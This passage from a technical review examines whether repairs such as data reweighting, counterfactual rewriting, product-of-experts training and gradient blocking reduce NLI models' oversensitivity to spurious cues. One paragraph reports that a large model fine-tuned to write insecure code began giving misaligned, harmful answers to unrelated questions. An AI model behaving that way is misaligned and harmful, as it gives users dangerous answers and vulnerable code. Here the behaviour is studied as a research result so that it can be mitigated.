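| Misleading cue with a control edit | How much more a cue changes the answers than a harmless edit does | Reliance on cues nobody thought to test, or, without a second model, whether fine-tuning caused it |
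| Word attributions | Which words a given method credits with the prediction | Whether the model should have used those words |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy on a chosen group of examples | Which features produced the confidence |

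## Whether removing the artefact removes the oversensitivity

If artefacts in the training data cause oversensitivity, weakening them should make a model's answers steadier under harmless edits. Jia and Wu's experiment with a planted annotation supports this prediction, because models followed the annotation far less often when it was less reliable in training. But Jia and Wu controlled this cue completely, and it had no bearing on the right answer. Real cues are numerous, overlap with each other and often carry meaning.

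Researchers have tried to repair models by changing the data, the training loss or the model's internal vectors. Most of them judged the result by accuracy on difficult examples, which can improve even if the model is just as oversensitive, for instance because it has learned to handle passive sentences. A direct test is to edit an input without changing its right answer, and compare how strongly the model responds to the edit before and after the repair.

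### Rebalancing the data

The most obvious repair is to make a cue equally common under every label. A developer can discard examples, add new ones, or give some examples more weight in the loss. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, chose weights that would balance thousands of words at once. If example i has weight q_i and there are K labels, they wanted every word and every label to satisfy

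(sum of q_i over examples with the word and the label) / (sum of q_i over all examples with the word) = 1/K

No set of weights satisfied this exactly, so they searched for the set with the smallest squared errors. On SNLI, the deviation from an even split, averaged over 3,866 words, fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. It fell from 15.4 to 4.7 on Quora Question Pairs and from 4.2 to 1.2 on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The deviation grew on MNLI, which already had little bias of this kind, and they left that dataset out of the next step.

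They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original and the reweighted data. For the words most strongly linked to each label, they compared accuracy on test examples with the word's usual label and on those with another label. They used a permutation test to calculate how likely such a large advantage for the usual labels would be if the errors were spread at random. On SNLI, this probability was at most 2 × 10⁻²³ before reweighting and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ after. On Quora Question Pairs, it was still at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after reweighting. The evidence of bias disappeared only on QNLI, where it was weak from the start.

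Pre-training was not the only source of the remaining bias. Serrano and colleagues also trained an older type of network from scratch on each dataset and found strong evidence of bias in every case. They write that reweighting weakened this evidence too, but in their figures for Quora Question Pairs it became stronger, with the probability falling from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶².

One likely reason is that the data contains too few varied counterexamples. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance this word, each of the 13 would need about 2 × 2,368/13 = 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model can memorise 13 heavily weighted pairs without learning how "nobody" works in a new sentence.

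The weights also strengthened the link between longer cues and labels. In a sample of 200 two-word phrases from SNLI, the average deviation from the overall label shares rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. A model could therefore learn much the same bias from phrases instead of single words. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument that models can still exploit combinations of simple features after those features have been balanced.

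These results show that models trained on a reweighted dataset still have uneven accuracy, but not how much their reliance on words fell, because the permutation test measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or less reliable. SNLI's captions describe photographs, which rarely reveal what somebody's "favorite" thing is, so a non-neutral pair with this word may be odd. Serrano and colleagues did not edit their test examples, so they did not measure sensitivity.

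### Rewriting the examples

Developers can also write new examples in which the cue has a different label, instead of reweighting old ones. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in 2019. They asked people to revise a text just enough to change its label, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Anything left unchanged, such as the director's name, then appears once under each label and can no longer predict the label.

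How well the method works depends on what editors change. In a 2022 study of such data, Joshi and He found that editors' changes were too uniform to teach a model all the features that matter. If editors reverse a review's sentiment only by swapping adjectives, for example, their edits don't teach the model about sarcasm. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen other spurious correlations, as Serrano and colleagues note. An editor who makes contradictions by inserting "not" strengthens the link between "not" and contradiction, which the data should weaken. Both studies of human edits mainly measured accuracy, including on new kinds of text, rather than the response to harmless edits.

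*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses GPT-5 mini instead of human editors. Jaimes selected SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained one of the strongest two-word cues, and had the model rewrite each premise so that the label changed. For example, if the rewritten premise says the boys on a trampoline are "inside", the unchanged hypothesis "The boys are outside" becomes a contradiction. Two language models had to approve each new pair. In the resulting test set, "nobody is" appeared equally often with the contradiction label and with other labels.

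Jaimes then trained ELECTRA-Small further on 14,631 originals and their rewritten versions, mixed with an equal number of other SNLI pairs, with a new set drawn for each pass. The model's consistency, the share of test pairs for which it labelled both versions correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by one point, compared with five when it trained without the other SNLI pairs.

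Every rewritten premise changes the right answer, so this is a test of overstability. It cannot show whether the model became less oversensitive, and a model that changed its answers more readily might also do better. The rewriting also introduced a new artefact, because none of the new pairs is neutral, in training or in the test. If GPT-5 mini's premises have a recognisable style, the model could have learned to rule out "neutral" whenever it detected that style.

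### Training against a model that knows only the cues

The product-of-experts method leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Developers first train a weak model that can see only the cues, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. During the main training, they multiply its probabilities by those of the main model. If the main model gives label k the probability p_k and the cue model gives it b_k, the combined probability is

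P_k = p_k b_k / (p_1 b_1 + … + p_K b_K)

The loss is −log P for the correct label, and training adjusts only the main model. Developers then use the main model without the cue model.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "not", and the main model has so far learned little:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue model (b) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model (p) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
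| Product | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| Combined (P) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

If the hypothesis is "The dog is not moving" and the right label is contradiction, the combined model already assigns that label a probability of 0.95. The pull on the main model's score for that label is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, compared with 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 in ordinary training. If the hypothesis is "The dog is not asleep" and the right label is entailment, the pull is 0.97 instead of 0.70. Training with the combined model therefore gives the counterexample about 18 times the influence of the typical example, up from 1.4 times in ordinary training.

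Multiplying the two models' probabilities adds their log-odds. If the cue model already adds ln 9 for the word "not", the main model gains nothing by adding it again. The main model should therefore end up with a smaller weight for the cue and react less when somebody inserts the word. But this works only for cues that the cue model captures, and a hypothesis-only model cannot capture word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

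Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses the name for a different method. It multiplies each example's loss by a weight that falls as the cue model becomes more confident:

w = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the cue model's highest probability, λ is 1.5 and ε is a small constant. The formula ignores whether the cue model is right. In the example above, c is 0.90 for both hypotheses, so the valuable counterexample loses as much weight as the typical contradiction.

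On SNLI, Mathew's method reduced ELECTRA-Small's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance on the artefact, since even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, and describes the comparison of different values of λ as simulated. Mathew also reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on behavioural tests. One of these tests used paraphrases and could have measured oversensitivity, but Mathew gives no separate results for it. Overall, the paper is weak evidence for or against the idea that removing the artefact removes the oversensitivity.

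### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi and colleagues distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name, from necessary ones, such as "not". They use this distinction to explain why the same repair can be enough for one cue but not for another.

An irrelevant feature predicts the label only through an accident of data collection. Once a developer balances the data, the feature no longer helps the model predict the label. A necessary feature still affects the label after balancing, in combination with the rest of the text. Balancing can help here too, because it trains the model more on rare combinations such as double negation, but it should not make the model ignore the feature.

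To test this, they balanced the labels of MNLI pairs within groups. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, which they had added to the end of hypotheses, mostly in neutral pairs. The necessary feature was word overlap. They trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other, for example training on high-overlap pairs and testing on low-overlap pairs.

The exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy. In the overlap experiment, the model did much worse on the group it had not seen, especially on entailments, even though overlap predicted nothing in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. The model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" for a pair with high overlap, but may need to know that the northern part of Canada is cold for one with low overlap. This is a good explanation of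 the gap, but it also makes the gap weak evidence about sensitivity, because the experiment measured accuracy on different pairs and never changed the overlap within a pair.

They also tried erasing each feature from the model's vectors. The method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and then removes the direction w that the classifier uses. If w has length one, each vector h becomes

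h − (w · h)w

The procedure repeats until no linear classifier can detect the feature well. For overlap this took about 300 rounds, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments fell sharply at the same point. Erasing the exclamation marks did no significant harm. A model that cannot tell whether two sentences share words lacks part of what it needs to compare them, so erasure can make a model less sensitive to a necessary feature by making it worse at the task.

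A repair can succeed even if the feature remains readable, because a model must still represent "not" to handle "not good" correctly. Joshi and colleagues measured how far a classifier could compress the feature's labels by dividing the number of bits needed without a classifier by the minimum description length. For the exclamation marks, discarding examples to balance the data reduced this ratio from 47.6 to 10.2. Product of experts reduced it only to 42.9, and a related method raised it slightly. For overlap, all three methods raised the ratio a little, from 3.5 to between 3.6 and 4.2.

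### Blocking a direction during low-rank fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, avoid erasing anything that the model learned in pre-training. Their method, GRASP, works on low-rank fine-tuning and needs no list of cues:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, which produces a correction BA to each adapted weight matrix.
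2. Find the strongest single pattern in each correction. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length one.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning can add little to it. The method assumes that the spurious signal is the same in every example, that the real task is varied, and that the pre-trained model assigns the signal low probability. The signal should then dominate the correction. If these assumptions fail, the strongest pattern could come from the task instead.

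In one experiment, a 32-billion-weight model trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Of its coherent answers to general questions, 4.0% were misaligned after normal fine-tuning and none were after GRASP. With GRASP, it still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after normal fine-tuning. In another experiment, training a small model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit shifted its politics on other topics. GRASP reduced the increase in right-leaning answers from 13.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

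A version that found the direction from labelled examples was less stable. It cut misaligned answers to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate was back up to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues believe the model had learned to produce the same behaviour through other directions, much as bias can move from words to phrases in a reweighted dataset.

The spurious signal in these experiments is a persona or political slant shared by the training answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured behaviour on unrelated prompts but did not compare answers to a prompt with and without an added cue, so their results do not directly address oversensitivity. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, also measured task performance rather than sensitivity. They target correlations from pre-training by splitting a prediction into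 two steps. With only 100 training examples, their 3-billion-weight models outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and larger models on two reasoning benchmarks, both in and out of distribution.

### A comparison on the same models

Ravuru and Srivastava applied several repairs to BERT, using the cues that their system UNMASK had confirmed. One was last-layer retraining, in which they froze the encoder and fitted a new output layer on data where each combination of cue and label was equally common. This can work when the encoder already represents the intended feature but the output layer gives too much weight to the cue.

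The table shows averages over three training runs. For CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, with one group of toxic comments and one group of harmless comments mentioning each of eight identities.

| Method | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts, with more weight for rare combinations of cue and label | 65.0% | 64.7% |
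| Retraining the last layer | No gain | 71.8% |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Erasing the cues' directions | 57.3% | 65.4% |

The best method for HANS gained 12.6 points there and lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. But accuracy on non-entailments was only 19% for the subsequence shortcut and 35% for the constituent shortcut, below the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 55% for lexical overlap but varied widely between runs. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained only 4.1 points overall.

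A different method worked best on CivilComments, but it did not help BERT on NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so new output weights are enough, whereas the NLI cues are spread across all three labels. Erasure lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points, as one would expect from Joshi and colleagues' account of necessary features.

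Worst-group accuracy can also be a misleading measure of oversensitivity. BERT's worst group after ordinary fine-tuning was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its errors there were toxic comments labelled harmless. A model that labelled comments toxic because they named a group would make the opposite error, on harmless comments. The rise in worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% is an improvement, but it does not show that group names affect the model less.

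A comparison of cue lists supports the same conclusion. With product of experts, UNMASK's cues, which include many group names, gave a lower worst-group accuracy than a list made up only of insults (66.0% against 69.3%). Yet for each of the eight identities, UNMASK's cues made BERT more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a weaker link between identity and toxicity, which is plausible. If they are right, the model that relied less on group names had the lower worst-group accuracy.

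### How far the response to edits shrank

Ravuru and Srivastava also measured sensitivity more directly by repeating their counterfactual edits on some of the repaired BERT models. The table shows how much less the edits changed the models' probabilities.

| Method | Reduction in the response to edits | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 62.3% | 6.3 |
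| Retraining the last layer, with ordinary examples mixed in | 60.2% | 4.7 |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 61.9% | 5.9 |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 22.8 |

This is the best evidence among these studies that weakening natural cues reduces oversensitivity, and it suggests the reduction is partial. BERT's original response to shared words in MNLI was 15 points. If that fell by 62%, nearly 6 points would remain, which is still above the three-point threshold for counting a cue as used.

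The researchers did not run this test on the version of product of experts that did best on HANS, and they do not name the task behind the figures. If the task was NLI, the largest drop in sensitivity did not come with better accuracy. Retraining the last layer reduced the response to edits the most, but it did not improve accuracy on HANS and lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points.

The change in probability may also be smaller because the new output layer spreads probability more evenly across the labels and so responds less to every edit, including those that should change the answer. This test again lacks control edits, which would reveal such an effect, and Ravuru and Srivastava do not report how many answers still flipped.
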